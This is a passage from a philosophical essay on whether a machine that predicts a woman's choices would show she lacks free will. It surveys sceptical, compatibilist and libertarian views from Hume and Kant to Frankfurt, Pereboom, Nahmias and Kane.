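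To bring out that belief, they invent Mr Puppet. A scientist has chosen his genes and scripted his life so that he will commit a murder during a drug deal. Suppose we think Mr Puppet is not responsible. They ask what difference it would make if the same genes and events had come together without a scientist, since we all act from causes we did not choose.

Fileva and Tresan (2015), in *Will Retributivism Die and Will Neuroscience Kill It?*, note that this central argument uses no neuroscience. It also assumes that controlling someone's genes and surroundings is enough to guarantee a murder, the point a believer in free will would dispute. According to notes for a 2020 philosophy of law course at Pomona College, Greene and Cohen seem to have no way other than Mr Puppet of showing that people are implicitly incompatibilists. Fileva and Tresan agree with Greene and Cohen that retributive punishment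 should end, and they hope it will, but they expect growing compassion for prisoners to be the main cause.

The sceptics' argument is separate from the prediction that jurors will lose interest in free will. Jurors might lose interest because pictures of brains impressed them, and this would not show that they had reasoned well.

### Sceptics with and without determinism

The most widely read recent sceptic is Robert Sapolsky, a neuroscientist at Stanford. In 2004 he already hoped for a criminal justice system without blame, and his book *Determined* (2023) sets out his full case against free will. Sapolsky takes a single act, such as pulling a trigger, and works backwards through its causes: the neurons that fired a second earlier, the sights and smells of the last few minutes, the morning's hormone levels, months of stress or calm, adolescence, childhood, time in the womb, genes, and the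 culture that the person's ancestors built. He says that to show free will exists, someone would have to find a neuron whose firing was not influenced by any of these causes.

His view rests on determinism, at least at the scale of brains and behaviour. He also has chapters on chaos and quantum mechanics. Chaos makes systems hard to predict but no less determined, and he argues that quantum randomness, even if it affected behaviour, would make us erratic rather than free.

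Most of the evidence for Sapolsky's impressive list of causes consists of averages. A hard childhood raises the odds of violence, but many people with hard childhoods are never violent. To show that these causes together make a particular act inevitable, he would need something like Anna's machine or a general reason to believe in determinism. His demand for a neuron free of its own history is also very strict. Libertarians need only claim that a person's history does not completely fix the choice, and compatibilists do not require even that.

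Other sceptics do not rely on determinism, and one of their arguments is about self-creation. The lawyer Clarence Darrow, defending two young murderers in Chicago in 1924, said of one of them, "He did not make himself". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops this into the argument that Darrow's client is responsible for his crime only if he made himself the kind of person he is, and he did not. Nobody else did either, at least not from scratch. The philosopher Galen Strawson has a more careful version. What people do depends on what they are like, so to be truly responsible for their actions they would have to be responsible for what they are like. They would have to have chosen it, and they would have made that choice because of what they were like earlier, and so on without end. The weak point is the standard of responsibility, which no one could meet in any possible world. Strawson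 takes this as proof that true responsibility is impossible, but a critic may suspect that his standard is the wrong one.

Derk Pereboom, who calls his position hard incompatibilism, argues that we lack the free will that would make us deserve blame simply for having done wrong, whether our actions are determined or are the chance results of earlier events. A person who caused her choices directly, without any earlier event causing her to do so, would have this free will, but he doubts that such people exist. Gregg Caruso holds a similar view and applies it to criminal justice. We may quarantine people with a dangerous infection although they do not deserve it, but we owe them decent treatment. Caruso would treat dangerous offenders on the same principle, restraining them no more than safety requires and putting most of the effort into preventing crime.

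For Pereboom and Caruso, then, Anna would still not be free if the machine failed because some of her choices were matters of chance. Van Inwagen, who is not a sceptic himself, has supplied two good illustrations. Lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame quote his story of Jane, who is about to confess or stay silent. A pulse in her brain is approaching a fork. If it goes left she will confess, if it goes right she will not, and nothing determines which. Even a being that knew everything about her brain and the laws of nature, such as Laplace's demon, could not predict which way it would go. But Jane does not seem any freer as a result, because the pulse simply goes one way or the other.

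The second story, which the teaching site Peped quotes in *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism*, concerns Alice, who makes an undetermined choice between lying and telling the truth. Imagine that God rewinds the universe to just before the choice and replays it 1,001 times, and that Alice tells the truth 493 times and lies 508 times. Anyone watching would conclude that the next replay was a matter of chance. If so, the original choice was too, since nothing distinguishes it from the others. In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo similarly argues that libertarians have no plausible way to tell an undetermined choice from an openly randomised outcome, which nobody would call an exercise of free will.

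A randomiser would produce a steady proportion of lies across the replays, but so might someone who has strong reasons on both sides and really does decide each time. We cannot tell these cases apart from the proportion alone. A better question for the sceptic is what Alice contributes to the difference between the replays in which she lies and those in which she doesn't. Her character and reasons were the same in all of them, so neither can explain the difference.

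In his preface to the French translation of *An Essay on Free Will*, reproduced on the blog Scriptural Mormonism (2024), van Inwagen discusses the best argument he knows for thinking that undetermined acts are not free. He believes that the argument contains a flaw, but writes, "I haven't any idea what this flaw might be."

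## Why compatibilists say a predictable action can be free

David Hume saw the same problem with undetermined acts as van Inwagen, and for him it was a reason to be a compatibilist. In *Of Liberty and Necessity*, a section of his 1748 *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, he argued that we blame people for their actions because those actions come from something lasting in them. If a crime had no cause in the criminal's character, he would be as innocent after it as on the day he was born. Responsibility therefore needs a regular connection between people's characters and their actions, and that connection allows someone who knows a person well enough to predict what they will do.

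### The gaoler and the friends

Hume thought we predict people's actions all the time. He describes a prisoner who has no money to offer his gaoler. The prisoner sees that he cannot escape because of the gaoler's obstinacy as well as the walls and bars, and if he tries anything he will work on the stone and iron, which are more likely to give way. On the scaffold, he is as sure that the guards will stay loyal as he is that the axe will kill him. He foresees the soldiers refusing to let him go, then the executioner's stroke, then his own beheading, and he feels no difference between predicting the human choices and predicting the physical events.

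Hume held that necessity, in stones or in people, means only that similar events regularly follow similar events, and that we come to expect the one when we see the other. He argued that nobody has ever observed a further force by which a cause compels its effect. He defined liberty as the power to act or not to act as our will decides, which everyone has who is not a prisoner in chains. By that definition a gaoler is free, since he could open the door if he chose to, but his will is so settled that the prisoner can rely on him to keep it shut. Hume also thought that a spectator who knew every detail of our situation and temper could infer what we would do, even when it looks capricious. For example, an obliging person who gives a peevish answer may have toothache. This spectator is close to the intelligence that Laplace described more than sixty years later.

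John Stuart Mill took the same view of causes. In *A System of Logic* (1843), he held that if we knew a person thoroughly, and knew every temptation and pressure acting on them, we could predict their conduct as surely as any physical event. He added that we do not feel less free because our close friends are certain how we will act. If they are in doubt, we often take it as a sign that they do not know our character, and sometimes we even resent it. If Anna's sister had wondered aloud whether Anna would steal from their parents, Anna would likely have been offended.

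A sceptic can say that friends' confidence in predicting us is harmless only because we assume we could still surprise them. Mill denied that we assume this. He thought we hesitate to predict what a friend will do because we may not know all the circumstances, and never because we think the same person in the same circumstances might do something else.

Mill also answered people who think that their character was made for them and that they can't change it. He argued that circumstances form a person's character, but that one of those circumstances is the person's own wish to change it. Followers of the social reformer Robert Owen replied that the wish itself comes from circumstances. Mill agreed ("Most true", he wrote), but he thought it was a mistake to go from "I won't use this power unless I want to" to "I don't have it". His answer does not meet Galen Strawson's demand that responsible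 people must have made themselves from scratch, but Mill saw no need to meet such a demand.

### Conduct calculated like an eclipse

Immanuel Kant agreed with Hume that a predictable action can be free, but he rejected Hume's reason. In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he wrote that if we knew all of a man's motives, even the smallest, and every outside event that could affect them, we could calculate his future conduct "with as great certainty as a lunar or solar eclipse" and still maintain that the man is free.

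Kant rejected the idea that an action is free when its causes lie inside the person, calling it a "wretched subterfuge". He said it would give us the freedom of a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that turns by itself once somebody has wound it up. He argued that if the causes of an action go back to earlier times, whether they are springs or thoughts, they are out of our power when we act, because the past is out of our power. This is very nearly the consequence argument, which came two centuries later.

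Kant reconciled freedom with predictability by distinguishing things as they appear to us from things as they are in themselves. He held that time, and with it causation by earlier events, belongs only to appearances. On this view, Anna's past determines what an observer sees her do. But Anna as she is in herself is not in time, so nothing comes before her decision, and the whole pattern of conduct that the observer calculates is her own doing. A thief can therefore truly say that he could have chosen not to steal, even though an observer who knew enough about him would have predicted the theft.

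As Pereboom (2025) explains in *Kant on Free Will*, Kant claimed only that the idea of this freedom contains no contradiction and that morality gives us a practical reason to believe in it. He did not claim to know that we have it. Pereboom still finds the idea hard to believe. If the Anna we observe and the Anna in herself are the same person, past events both do and do not determine what she does. If they are two, the timeless Anna always freely chooses what physics has already settled for the other, though we would expect their choices to differ now and then. (A believer can say that God created only those free beings whose choices would fit the laws.) Pereboom also thinks that a wrongdoer could fairly object to a punishment justified only by a freedom nobody has any evidence for.

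*Transcendental idealism and Kant's reconciliation of determinism and libertarianism* (Beizaei, 2024) describes Kant as holding that freedom and determinism are incompatible, though both can be true of the same being under different aspects. Most compatibilists today reject Kant's appeal to things in themselves and side with Hume and Mill, so they have to explain how Anna differs from a mechanical device such as a turnspit.

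### What Anna has that a turnspit lacks

Being able to do what you want is not enough to act freely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives the example of a hallucinating person, who may do exactly what she wants with nothing in her way and still not act of her own free will. Later compatibilists therefore looked at how a person comes to want something and what she can do about that desire.

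Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. An addict who hates his craving but gives in to it acts on a desire he does not want to have. Anna takes the hospital job because she cares about being near her parents, and she is glad to care about this, so in Frankfurt's sense she acts on her own reasons. A correct forecast does not make those reasons any less hers, since the machine had to take them into account to predict correctly what she would do on Friday.

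John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza look at the process that leads to the action. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, they base their account on what they call guidance control. A person has it when her action comes from her own "mechanism", such as ordinary deliberation, and that mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons. This means that it recognises reasons in a regular and intelligible pattern, and that in at least one possible situation where there was good reason to act differently, it would lead her to do so. To test this, we keep the kind of process the same and change the reasons. If Anna's parents had been about to move abroad themselves, her week of lists and phone calls would probably have ended differently. The process in someone under hypnosis might have gone the same way whatever the reasons were.

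The card records what Anna does with the reasons she has, while her control depends on what she would do with other reasons. The two do not conflict. In fact the machine could measure her control. If an operator fed it altered data, in which her parents had sold their house, and it printed the name of the other employer, that would be evidence that she responds to reasons. (Mill was already near this idea. On the reading in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), a motive reduces my freedom if no good reason against it could defeat it.)

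Responding to a reason in only one possible situation may not be enough for control, however. Alfred Mele imagined an agoraphobic man who would not leave his house even for his daughter's wedding next door, but would run out if the house caught fire. The process behind his behaviour responds to a reason, yet it seems odd to say that he was in control when he missed the wedding.

In *Elbow Room* (1984), Daniel Dennett argued, roughly, that A controls B if A can get B into whichever of its normal states A wants. The past has no wants and cannot notice Anna's mistakes and correct them, so it does not control her, even though it caused her. Anna can correct herself. When she notices that the salary is dazzling her, she rings her sister, who will ask about their parents. A machine that prints a prediction on a card and puts it in a drawer doesn't control her either. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003),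 Dennett argued that people confuse what is determined with what is unavoidable. If the machine correctly predicts that Anna will step back from a passing bus, she still avoids the bus, and she does so because she sees it.

In *Your Brain as the Source of Free Will Worth Wanting*, Eddy Nahmias gives an account of this kind for a case very like Anna's, in which someone must choose between two job offers by five o'clock. Greene and Cohen had imagined showing people a film of their own neurons choosing soup or salad, to make free will look absurd. Nahmias considers a similar film of the job decision and sees nothing alarming in it if it shows the person's own weighing of the options leading to the choice.

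To identify which of the countless causes in the film is the source of the decision, he draws on the theory that causes are things we could intervene on to change their effects. One cause is more of a source than another if changing it, with everything else held fixed, makes a more specific difference to the outcome, and if its link to the outcome survives a wider range of changes in the background. If the wish for challenging work mattered most, removing it would change the decision, while keeping it and changing the salaries would not. That makes the wish more of a source than any event before the person's birth, even though all those events together, if determinism is true, were enough to produce the decision.

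A person's wish may be a better candidate for the cause of their decision than the neurons that carried the wish. If a different pattern of firing could have embodied the same wish, swapping the patterns would have left the decision unchanged, while removing the wish would have changed it. So a forecast that refers only to physical states does not show that wishes have no effect.

Nahmias's film might also show that the recruiter's tone of voice settled the matter, though the person never thought about it and would not have wanted it to count. Nahmias would then say that the choice was not free. In *Scientific Challenges to Free Will*, he distinguishes this threat, that our conscious reasoning does not properly produce our actions, from determinism and from the thesis that brain mechanisms explain the mind. A perfect record of forecasts does not show whether the threat is real, because that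 depends on how the machine makes them. If it can predict Friday's choice only by working through the lists, the phone call and the changes of mind, then those things mattered. If it could predict the hospital from one number in Monday's scan, whatever Anna went on to think during the week, she would have reason to worry.

Some evidence suggests that conscious planning affects what people do. *Why We Have Free Will*, Nahmias's article in Scientific American, describes a study of dieters by the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer and colleagues. Dieters who specifically planned to ignore thoughts of tempting food whenever they arose ate less of it than those who simply set out to lose weight. The study does not test whether determinism is true, but compatibilists do not need it to, because they think people can have free will even if determinism is true.

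Incompatibilists reply that the most important cause of an action need not be its ultimate source. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of this argument, a person is the ultimate source of her action only if nothing outside her guaranteed it, and under determinism something outside her always did. Compatibilists think this requirement is too strict. Whether they are right depends largely on the manipulation cases that Pereboom and others have devised.

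### Could Anna have taken the other job?

All these accounts describe the control Anna exercised, and none includes a power to do something else. Many people think free will requires that power, and for a long time compatibilists offered a simple account of it. On their account, Anna could have gone abroad because she would have done so if she had chosen to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards this account as refuted. In its example, Danielle is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father offers her a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily picks up the black one. She would have picked up the blond puppy if she had wanted to, but she was unable to pick it up because she could not want to.

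David Lewis gave a better answer in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981). He was replying to van Inwagen's premise that nobody has a choice about the laws of nature. Suppose that determinism is true, and that Anna, who accepted the hospital's offer, was able to decline it. If she had declined, then either the whole past would have been different or some actual law would have failed. Lewis thought it was usually the law that would have given way. That sounds like a magical power, and he replied that we need to separate two claims:

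- Anna is able to break a law of nature, by an act that would itself be a breach of the law or would cause one.
- Anna is able to do something such that, if she did it, a law of nature would have been broken.

Lewis distinguished the ability to do something that would itself break a law of nature, or cause one to be broken, from the ability to do something that would require a law to have been broken beforehand. Nobody has the first ability, which would include throwing a stone faster than light. Lewis accepted only that people can have the second. If Anna had declined the offer, a small breach would have occurred shortly beforehand, perhaps a few neurons firing when the actual laws required them to stay quiet. Her refusal would not have been the breach, and it would not have caused it, because it would have come later. The consequence argument, he said, needs her to lack the second ability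 but is appealing because she lacks the first.

Van Inwagen has complained that this still amounts to a power to work miracles, the power he thinks Sophie must attribute to Tim at the bar. In *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, Beebee sides with Lewis on that point, but she argues that his own view of laws cannot rule out that we are sometimes able to perform miracles. For instance, the breach might have been Anna's decision itself. Beebee's remedy is a broadly conditional account of abilities, on which what we are able to do depends on what we would do if certain conditions held. Incompatibilists tend to reject such accounts, and anyone who adopts one has to answer the case of Danielle and the puppies.

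### The intervener who never intervenes

Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) argues that a person can be responsible for an action even if he could not have done anything else, so compatibilists need not show that he could have. In Frankfurt's example, a man called Black wants Jones to do a certain thing. Black prefers not to reveal himself, so he waits until Jones is about to decide. If Black sees that Jones is going to decide on something else, he will make sure that Jones decides to do, and does, what Black wants. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black does not intervene.

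Jones could not have done otherwise, because Black would have prevented it. But he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black. Frankfurt concluded that a person can be responsible without having had an alternative, provided that the lack of one was not the reason he acted. If Frankfurt is right, step 4 of the argument from prediction fails, at least when "free will" means the control that responsibility requires. Even if a perfect forecast proved that Anna had only one possible future, we would still need to ask why she acted to decide whether she was responsible.

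Critics of Frankfurt have concentrated on Black's role as a predictor. To step in on time, Black needs a sign of Jones's decision before Jones makes it. Suppose that Jones always blushes before he decides to do what Black wants. Robert Kane and David Widerker, among others, asked what connects the blush to the decision. If the blush guarantees the decision, Frankfurt is assuming determinism, and an incompatibilist will not agree that Jones is responsible. If it makes the decision only likely, Jones could still have decided otherwise after blushing, when it was too late for Black to step in, so he had an alternative after all.

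Fischer replies that Frankfurt's defender can accept determinism here without begging the question. The story shows that Black's presence, which is enough to remove every alternative, makes no difference to our verdict on Jones. It does not have to show on its own that Jones is responsible if determinism is true. Anyone who thinks he is not responsible must give some other reason, such as the way his past produced the decision.

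Other philosophers have tried to remove the sign, so that Black does not need to foresee the man's decision. In 1998, Mele and David Robb imagined that Black starts a process in a man's brain that will produce the decision at a certain moment unless the man makes it himself at that very moment. He does make it himself, through undetermined deliberation, so Black's process has no effect. Critics have doubted whether one process can block another that is due to finish at exactly the same instant.

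Pereboom, though a sceptic, offers what may be the neatest version. Joe is tempted to claim a tax deduction that he knows is illegal. He is so inclined to cheat that he could decide against it only if he first gave the moral reasons a certain level of attention, and even then he might cheat. A neuroscientist has secretly implanted a device that will make him cheat if his attention reaches that level. It never does, and Joe cheats without the device's help. No earlier sign guaranteed his decision. Joe could have paid more attention, so he had an alternative of a sort. But paying more attention would not have been a decision to be honest, and he had no idea that it would have freed him from blame. It is hard to believe that he is to blame because he had that alternative.

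Pereboom is sceptical about free will, but he also uses Frankfurt's case and agrees with him that responsibility does not need alternatives. He is sceptical because he thinks we are not the right kind of source of our actions.

### Beliefs that cannot be mistaken

On Lewis's account, if Anna had gone abroad, events would have left their actual course only shortly before she chose. The machine had already printed the card on Monday, so the card would still have named the hospital, and it would have been wrong. Anna was therefore able to do something that would have made the forecast false. This is not paradoxical, because the machine could have erred even though it never does.

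Nelson Pike argued in *Divine Omniscience and Voluntary Action* (1965) that if God believed in advance that a person would do something, the person could not have done otherwise. In his example, Jones mowed his lawn on Saturday, and God had believed eighty years earlier that he would. A being who could be mistaken would not be God. If Jones had left the lawn alone, then God's belief would have been false, or God would not have held that belief, or the being who held it would not have been God. Pike thought that nobody on Saturday has the power to bring about any of these, so Jones was not able to leave the lawn alone.

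The argument does not depend on laws of nature or on God causing Jones to do anything. If it works, a forecast alone is enough to remove the ability to do otherwise. Mill had treated the problem only briefly, observing that religious defenders of free will had always thought it consistent with God's foreknowledge, "and if with divine, then with any other foreknowledge". Pike denies that free will is consistent with divine foreknowledge, but he insists that human foreknowledge is different, because if an ordinary acquaintance had known that Jones would mow, Jones would still have had the power to do something that would have made the acquaintance's belief false.

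The best-known reply goes back to the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, and Marilyn Adams revived it in 1967. Some facts that sound as if they are about the past are partly about the future. On Monday, for example, Anna was four days away from accepting the hospital's offer. If she had gone abroad on Friday instead, that would never have been true of Monday, but nobody would say she had changed the past. Adams suggested that facts about God's beliefs are similar. Only a being who is never wrong counts as God, so "God believed that Jones would mow" is partly a fact about Saturday, when Jones mows, and Jones may have some control over it. Critics answer that a belief is a state of mind at a particular time, and they find it hard to see how Jones could have any control over God's state of mind eighty years earlier.

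Whichever side of that dispute is right, neither position describes Anna's machine. The ink on the card is wholly a fact about Monday, but nothing about the ink makes the prediction true. Only the past and the laws of nature could guarantee that, and an argument that starts from them is the consequence argument again.

### Professor Plum and the neuroscientists

The main objection to compatibilism today does not depend on a premise about the ability to do otherwise. Greene and Cohen's Mr Puppet example is a rough version of it. Pereboom set out another version in *Living without Free Will* (2001) and later refined it. His argument proceeds by small steps through four cases. In all four, Professor Plum kills Ms White for his own advantage. The killing always fits his character, he endorses the desire he acts on, and his deliberation responds to reasons, so he meets the conditions that compatibilists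 have proposed.

| Case | What causes Plum's reasoning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button just before he deliberates, which makes his reasoning strongly selfish |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life so that he often reasons selfishly |
| 3 | His family and community trained him rigorously in childhood to reason in this way |
| 4 | An ordinary upbringing in a world where determinism is true |

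Most people feel that Plum is not to blame in case 1. Pereboom then asks what could make him blameworthy in case 2 if he was not in case 1, and so on down the table. He finds no difference that matters, and concludes that Plum is not to blame in case 4 either. He thinks the best explanation is that causes beyond Plum's control determine what he does in all four cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism*, cases like these pose problems for the accounts of Frankfurt, Fischer and Susan Wolf.

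Nahmias uses his account of sources to distinguish the manipulated Plum from the Plum of case 4. When neuroscientists have the knowledge and power to make Plum kill, their intention is the cause most firmly tied to the killing, because they would have adjusted the settings if he had been inclined to hesitate. In case 4 nothing outside Plum has this role, so he is the source of the killing. This fits what was said about Anna's machine, which has as much information about her as the neuroscientists have about Plum but does not try to bring anything about.

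Pereboom answers those who rely on the manipulators' intentions by replacing the neuroscientists with a machine that came together by chance, has no purposes, and affects Plum's brain in the same way. Plum seems no more to blame than before. Nahmias could say that Plum is more to blame, or that even a mindless machine can be the source of the killing if it is linked to it firmly enough. Nahmias does allow that being a source is a matter of degree, which may be a sensible view of case 3, where a community partly intends what Plum becomes.

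Michael McKenna (2008) replies without looking for a difference between the cases. He starts with an ordinary man who grew up in an ordinary way and commits a murder. Unless we already accept incompatibilism, we have no reason to be sure that this man is blameless. If the differences between the cases really don't matter, we should also be less sure that Plum is blameless in case 1. This reply requires us to distrust a strong reaction to case 1, which many people are unwilling to do. But it does show that the similarity between the cases doesn't by itself settle whether we should conclude that the ordinary man is blameless or doubt that Plum is blameless in case 1.

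Hume considered a version of the problem in which a man who lights a fuse is answerable for the explosion however long the fuse is. By the same reasoning, a Creator who set the world going seems answerable for every crime in it, and the criminals perhaps for none. Hume admitted that he could not explain how God escapes the blame, but he was not worried that the criminals would escape it. Someone who has lost a large sum to a robber is no less angry after reflecting on the order of the universe, and Hume saw no reason why that reflection should change our moral judgements either. Pereboom would say that this explains why we go on blaming people but does not show that they deserve it.

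The two sides can disagree less than their labels suggest. Pereboom denies that anyone deserves to suffer just for having done wrong, but he would still protest against wrongdoing to protect people, reform wrongdoers and repair relationships. Nahmias agrees that nobody could deserve eternal suffering, and he does not want wrongdoers to suffer for the sake of suffering. But he thinks that Plum, in case 4, deserves to be made to understand what he did to Ms White, and that this may have to hurt.

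## Why libertarians say free choices cannot all be predicted

Nahmias and Pereboom disagree about blame, but both can accept that Anna's machine could exist, whereas libertarians have to deny it. Libertarians agree with the sceptic that if someone could derive all of Anna's actions from physical data and the laws of nature, she would never have had a real alternative and so would not be free. But they think she is free, at least sometimes, so they conclude that nobody could derive all her actions this way, however good the scanner.

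This argument infers a claim about the physical world from our freedom, so it needs good evidence that we are free. Some libertarians, including Timothy O'Connor, appeal to what deciding feels like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* reports the objection that nobody could learn about the laws of nature by noticing how it feels to choose. It also reports the reply that someone who feels herself falling can infer that the laws of nature allow falling. The comparison is not very convincing, because people in a deterministic world would presumably also feel that their options were open. Van Inwagen appeals to moral responsibility instead. He thinks we have good reason to believe that we are sometimes responsible for what we do, and that responsibility requires free will.

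Neither kind of evidence tells us where the machine would go wrong, or why.

### Peter and Paul

In *Time and Free Will* (1889, English translation 1910), the French philosopher Henri Bergson rejected Kant's view that with enough knowledge we could calculate a person's conduct as we calculate an eclipse. He imagines that Peter has a serious decision to make, and that a philosopher called Paul, perhaps living centuries earlier, knows all the conditions under which Peter will act. He then asks whether Paul could predict Peter's choice.

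Bergson first asks what knowing those conditions would involve. They include Peter's feelings and how strong each one is. Peter knows how strong a feeling is by having it, while Paul can only judge its importance from outside, perhaps noting that Peter's loyalty counts for more than his ambition. But we judge the importance of a motive by what the person finally did, as a novelist who already knows the ending does, and Paul is still trying to predict what Peter will do.

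Otherwise, Paul must have the feelings himself, in Peter's order and for as long as Peter has them, because the effects of a feeling build up for as long as it lasts. He cannot skip the dull parts, since nobody can tell that an incident was insignificant before knowing how things turned out. By the end he has Peter's whole history, and Bergson thinks that nothing distinguishes the two men, so Paul would be making the decision himself rather than predicting it.

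Bergson argues that astronomers can predict eclipses because they can leave out the time in between. If everything in the universe began to move twice as fast, the equations for the next eclipse would stay the same, but people would sense a change in their days. An astronomer can therefore compress centuries into a few seconds of calculation without losing anything. Bergson thought that compressing a person's week in this way would leave out what the person's decision comes from.

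Bergson's conclusion resembles Aaronson's worry that a perfect predictor of Anna would be a second Anna. But it has a weakness as an argument against Anna's machine, because the machine never estimates how strongly Anna feels about anything. It predicts what her body will do from the physics of her body and surroundings, and that is enough unless her feelings affect what she does in a way that physics leaves out. Bergson believed that they do, but the story of Peter and Paul assumes this without showing it. The story may even help the determinist, who can say that if anyone with Peter's exact past would do what Peter did, then Peter's past settled his choice. Bergson answers that such a person would be Peter.

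Bergson is an unusual ally for libertarians, because he thought it meaningless to ask whether Peter could have chosen otherwise. He argued that asking this assumes deliberation is like a forking road, when no road exists until Peter has acted.

### Kane's self-forming choices

Most libertarians today instead expect prediction to fail because they think some of the events involved in deciding are undetermined. They disagree about which events these are, and so about when the machine would fail.

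Alfred Mele and Laura Ekstrom have each developed an account in which chance comes early in the process leading to a choice, although Ekstrom has since criticised hers. On Mele's version, chance may affect which beliefs come to mind while a person deliberates. Suppose nothing settles in advance whether Anna will remember on Wednesday how lonely she was when she last lived abroad. On Monday the machine cannot predict which job she will take. Once she has either remembered or failed to, her choice may be certain, and a scan on Thursday would then predict it correctly. Many incompatibilists will find this disappointing, because by Thursday Anna's choice follows from earlier events, and it was not up to her whether she remembered.

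Robert Kane, whose theory is the most discussed, places the chance in the choice itself, but only in some choices. He holds that a person is ultimately responsible for an action only if nothing determined it, or if whatever determined it came at least partly from her own earlier undetermined actions. Anna may be so devoted to her parents that she could not now bring herself to miss her father's seventieth birthday. She can still go freely if her devotion grew partly out of earlier choices that could have gone either way.

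Kane calls those earlier choices self-forming. They happen when a person is torn, typically between what she thinks she ought to do and what she would like to do. She makes an effort to resist temptation, and Kane suggests that this effort has no exact strength, much as a particle in quantum mechanics, on the usual interpretation, does not have both an exact position and an exact momentum. Just as it can be undetermined whether such a particle will get through a barrier, it is undetermined whether her effort will succeed. Whichever option she chooses, she chooses it for reasons she already had, and by choosing she makes those reasons the ones she most wants to act on.

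A libertarian of this kind can accept that the machine predicts Anna's choices correctly nearly all the time. How long would it take to find a wrong prediction?

Suppose that one choice in 1,000 is self-forming, with an even chance of going either way, and that the machine predicts all the others perfectly. It can only guess at the self-forming choices, so it makes an average of one error in every 2,000 predictions. The probability of n correct predictions in a row is (1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 6,000. An investigator who wants a 95% chance of seeing an error therefore needs about 6,000 predictions, of which only about six will concern self-forming choices. A flawless run of 1,000 would be very weak evidence against Kane's theory, since it would have a probability of 61% if the theory were true. If the odds in self-forming choices are 90 to 10 instead of even, the machine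 can always predict the likelier option, and the investigator needs about 30,000 predictions.

She can save a lot of work by testing only choices people say they are torn over. If each of these choices had an even chance of going either way, the machine would have a one in 32 chance of forecasting five in a row correctly. Five correct forecasts of torn choices would therefore give her slightly stronger evidence than 6,000 correct forecasts of choices in general. But a libertarian need not accept that every torn choice is open.

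A wrong prediction would not show that the libertarian was right, because the machine might have had poor data. Suppes (1994), in *Voluntary Motion, Biological Computation, and Free Will*, argued that no data could tell us whether an unstable human action is undetermined or is the deterministic result of tiny causes with large effects. He thought the best evidence of free will was that people constantly correct their movements to reach a goal, as they do on the way to buy milk, and that they have to do this whether or not determinism is true.

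### Luck

If the machine wrongly predicted one of Anna's choices, that would also raise the question of what she contributed to the choice. Van Inwagen's replays of Alice's choice raise this problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it using possible worlds. A woman decides to steal, although until that moment there was a chance that she would not. In another world exactly like ours up to the decision, she stays honest. The difference between the two worlds seems to be luck, so it is hard to hold her responsible for it.

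Moore's *Libertarian Free Will and the Physical Indeterminism Luck Objection* opens with a physical version of the luck objection. Maddy leaves a comfortable couch to get a beer, but she almost stays put. If undetermined physical events in her brain tip the balance, and she has no control over those events, then she seems to have no control over whether she gets up.

Some libertarians answer that the woman's reasons do explain what she did. Her desire for money made the theft more likely and then caused it. If she had stayed honest, her wish to do right would have caused that. Christopher Franklin has developed this reply in detail. It explains each outcome taken alone, but someone worried about luck wants to know why she acted on her desire for money instead of her wish to do right.

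Kane answers that if the woman's effort to resist has no exact strength, nobody can speak of her making exactly the same effort in two worlds, so the comparison between them fails. Ishtiyaque Haji and Mele reply that the comparison works just as well with worlds that are as similar as possible. Kane also points out that we can be responsible for succeeding at something even when success was a matter of chance. If a man hits a glass tabletop, trying to shatter it, and it breaks, he may well be responsible for breaking it even though nothing determined whether it would break. In the same way, a person who tries to do the right thing and succeeds has done what she was trying to do.

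That covers only people who resist temptation. To cover the others, Kane proposed that a torn person makes two efforts at once, one towards each choice, so whichever choice she makes, she succeeds at something she was trying to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts whether it makes sense to try to make one particular choice, and whether it could be rational to try for two incompatible ones. Its deeper objection is that the efforts behind a self-forming choice must themselves be free, just as the man is responsible for the broken glass because he was free when he set about breaking it. Kane says that these efforts come from a character that earlier free choices helped to form, but this cannot be true of a person's first free choice.

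Mele begins with that first choice, which a young child will make, and points out that a young child is only slightly responsible for anything. A boy might decide not to snatch his sister's toy when, until he decided, there was a chance that he would. It is hard to believe that he deserves no credit. Choices like this one change the odds in later choices, and people become more responsible as they grow up because they have had a growing share in setting their own odds. On this account, if the best possible machine gave Anna a 70% chance of taking the hospital job, her own earlier choices would have helped to set that figure.

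Mele's answer seems better than Kane's, because Mele accepts that some luck remains and asks how much luck is compatible with responsibility. But his answer depends on the boy deserving credit, and a sceptic can say that we praise the boy only to encourage him.

### Agents as causes

Pereboom raises a related objection in *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*. If a decision results only from events, such as having a desire or noticing a reason, and those events leave two outcomes open, then the person does not settle which one occurs.

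Some libertarians say that a person literally causes her own decisions. In most accounts causes are events, as when a stone's hitting a window causes the window to break. Roderick Chisholm, O'Connor and Helen Steward hold that a person can also be a cause, and that her causing something cannot be reduced to events inside her. In Steward's terms, a woman who raises her arm settles whether it rises, which nothing had settled before. Carl Ginet goes further and holds that a free action need not have any cause, although many everyday actions plainly do. A man who buys chocolate cake because his wife asked for it would have bought carrot cake if she had asked for that.

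Suppose Leo is deciding whether to lie, and he causes himself to decide on the truth. There could still be a world exactly like ours until that moment in which he causes himself to decide on the lie. Critics, including van Inwagen, conclude that agent causation leaves the difference just as much a matter of luck as before. Defenders reply that the difference lies in how Leo uses his free will, which is exactly what we should want from an account of free will. This reply is fair if Leo's causing something really is different from its merely happening in him, but defenders have had trouble explaining the difference. Richard Taylor, who believed in agent causation, admitted that it was strange.

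More recent defenders of agent causation try to make it less strange by arguing that things, not events, are the basic causes everywhere in nature. For example, the sun burns skin, and water dissolves sugar. But on this view an electron, which nobody thinks is free, may also be an undetermined cause of what it does.

### Agreeing with the odds
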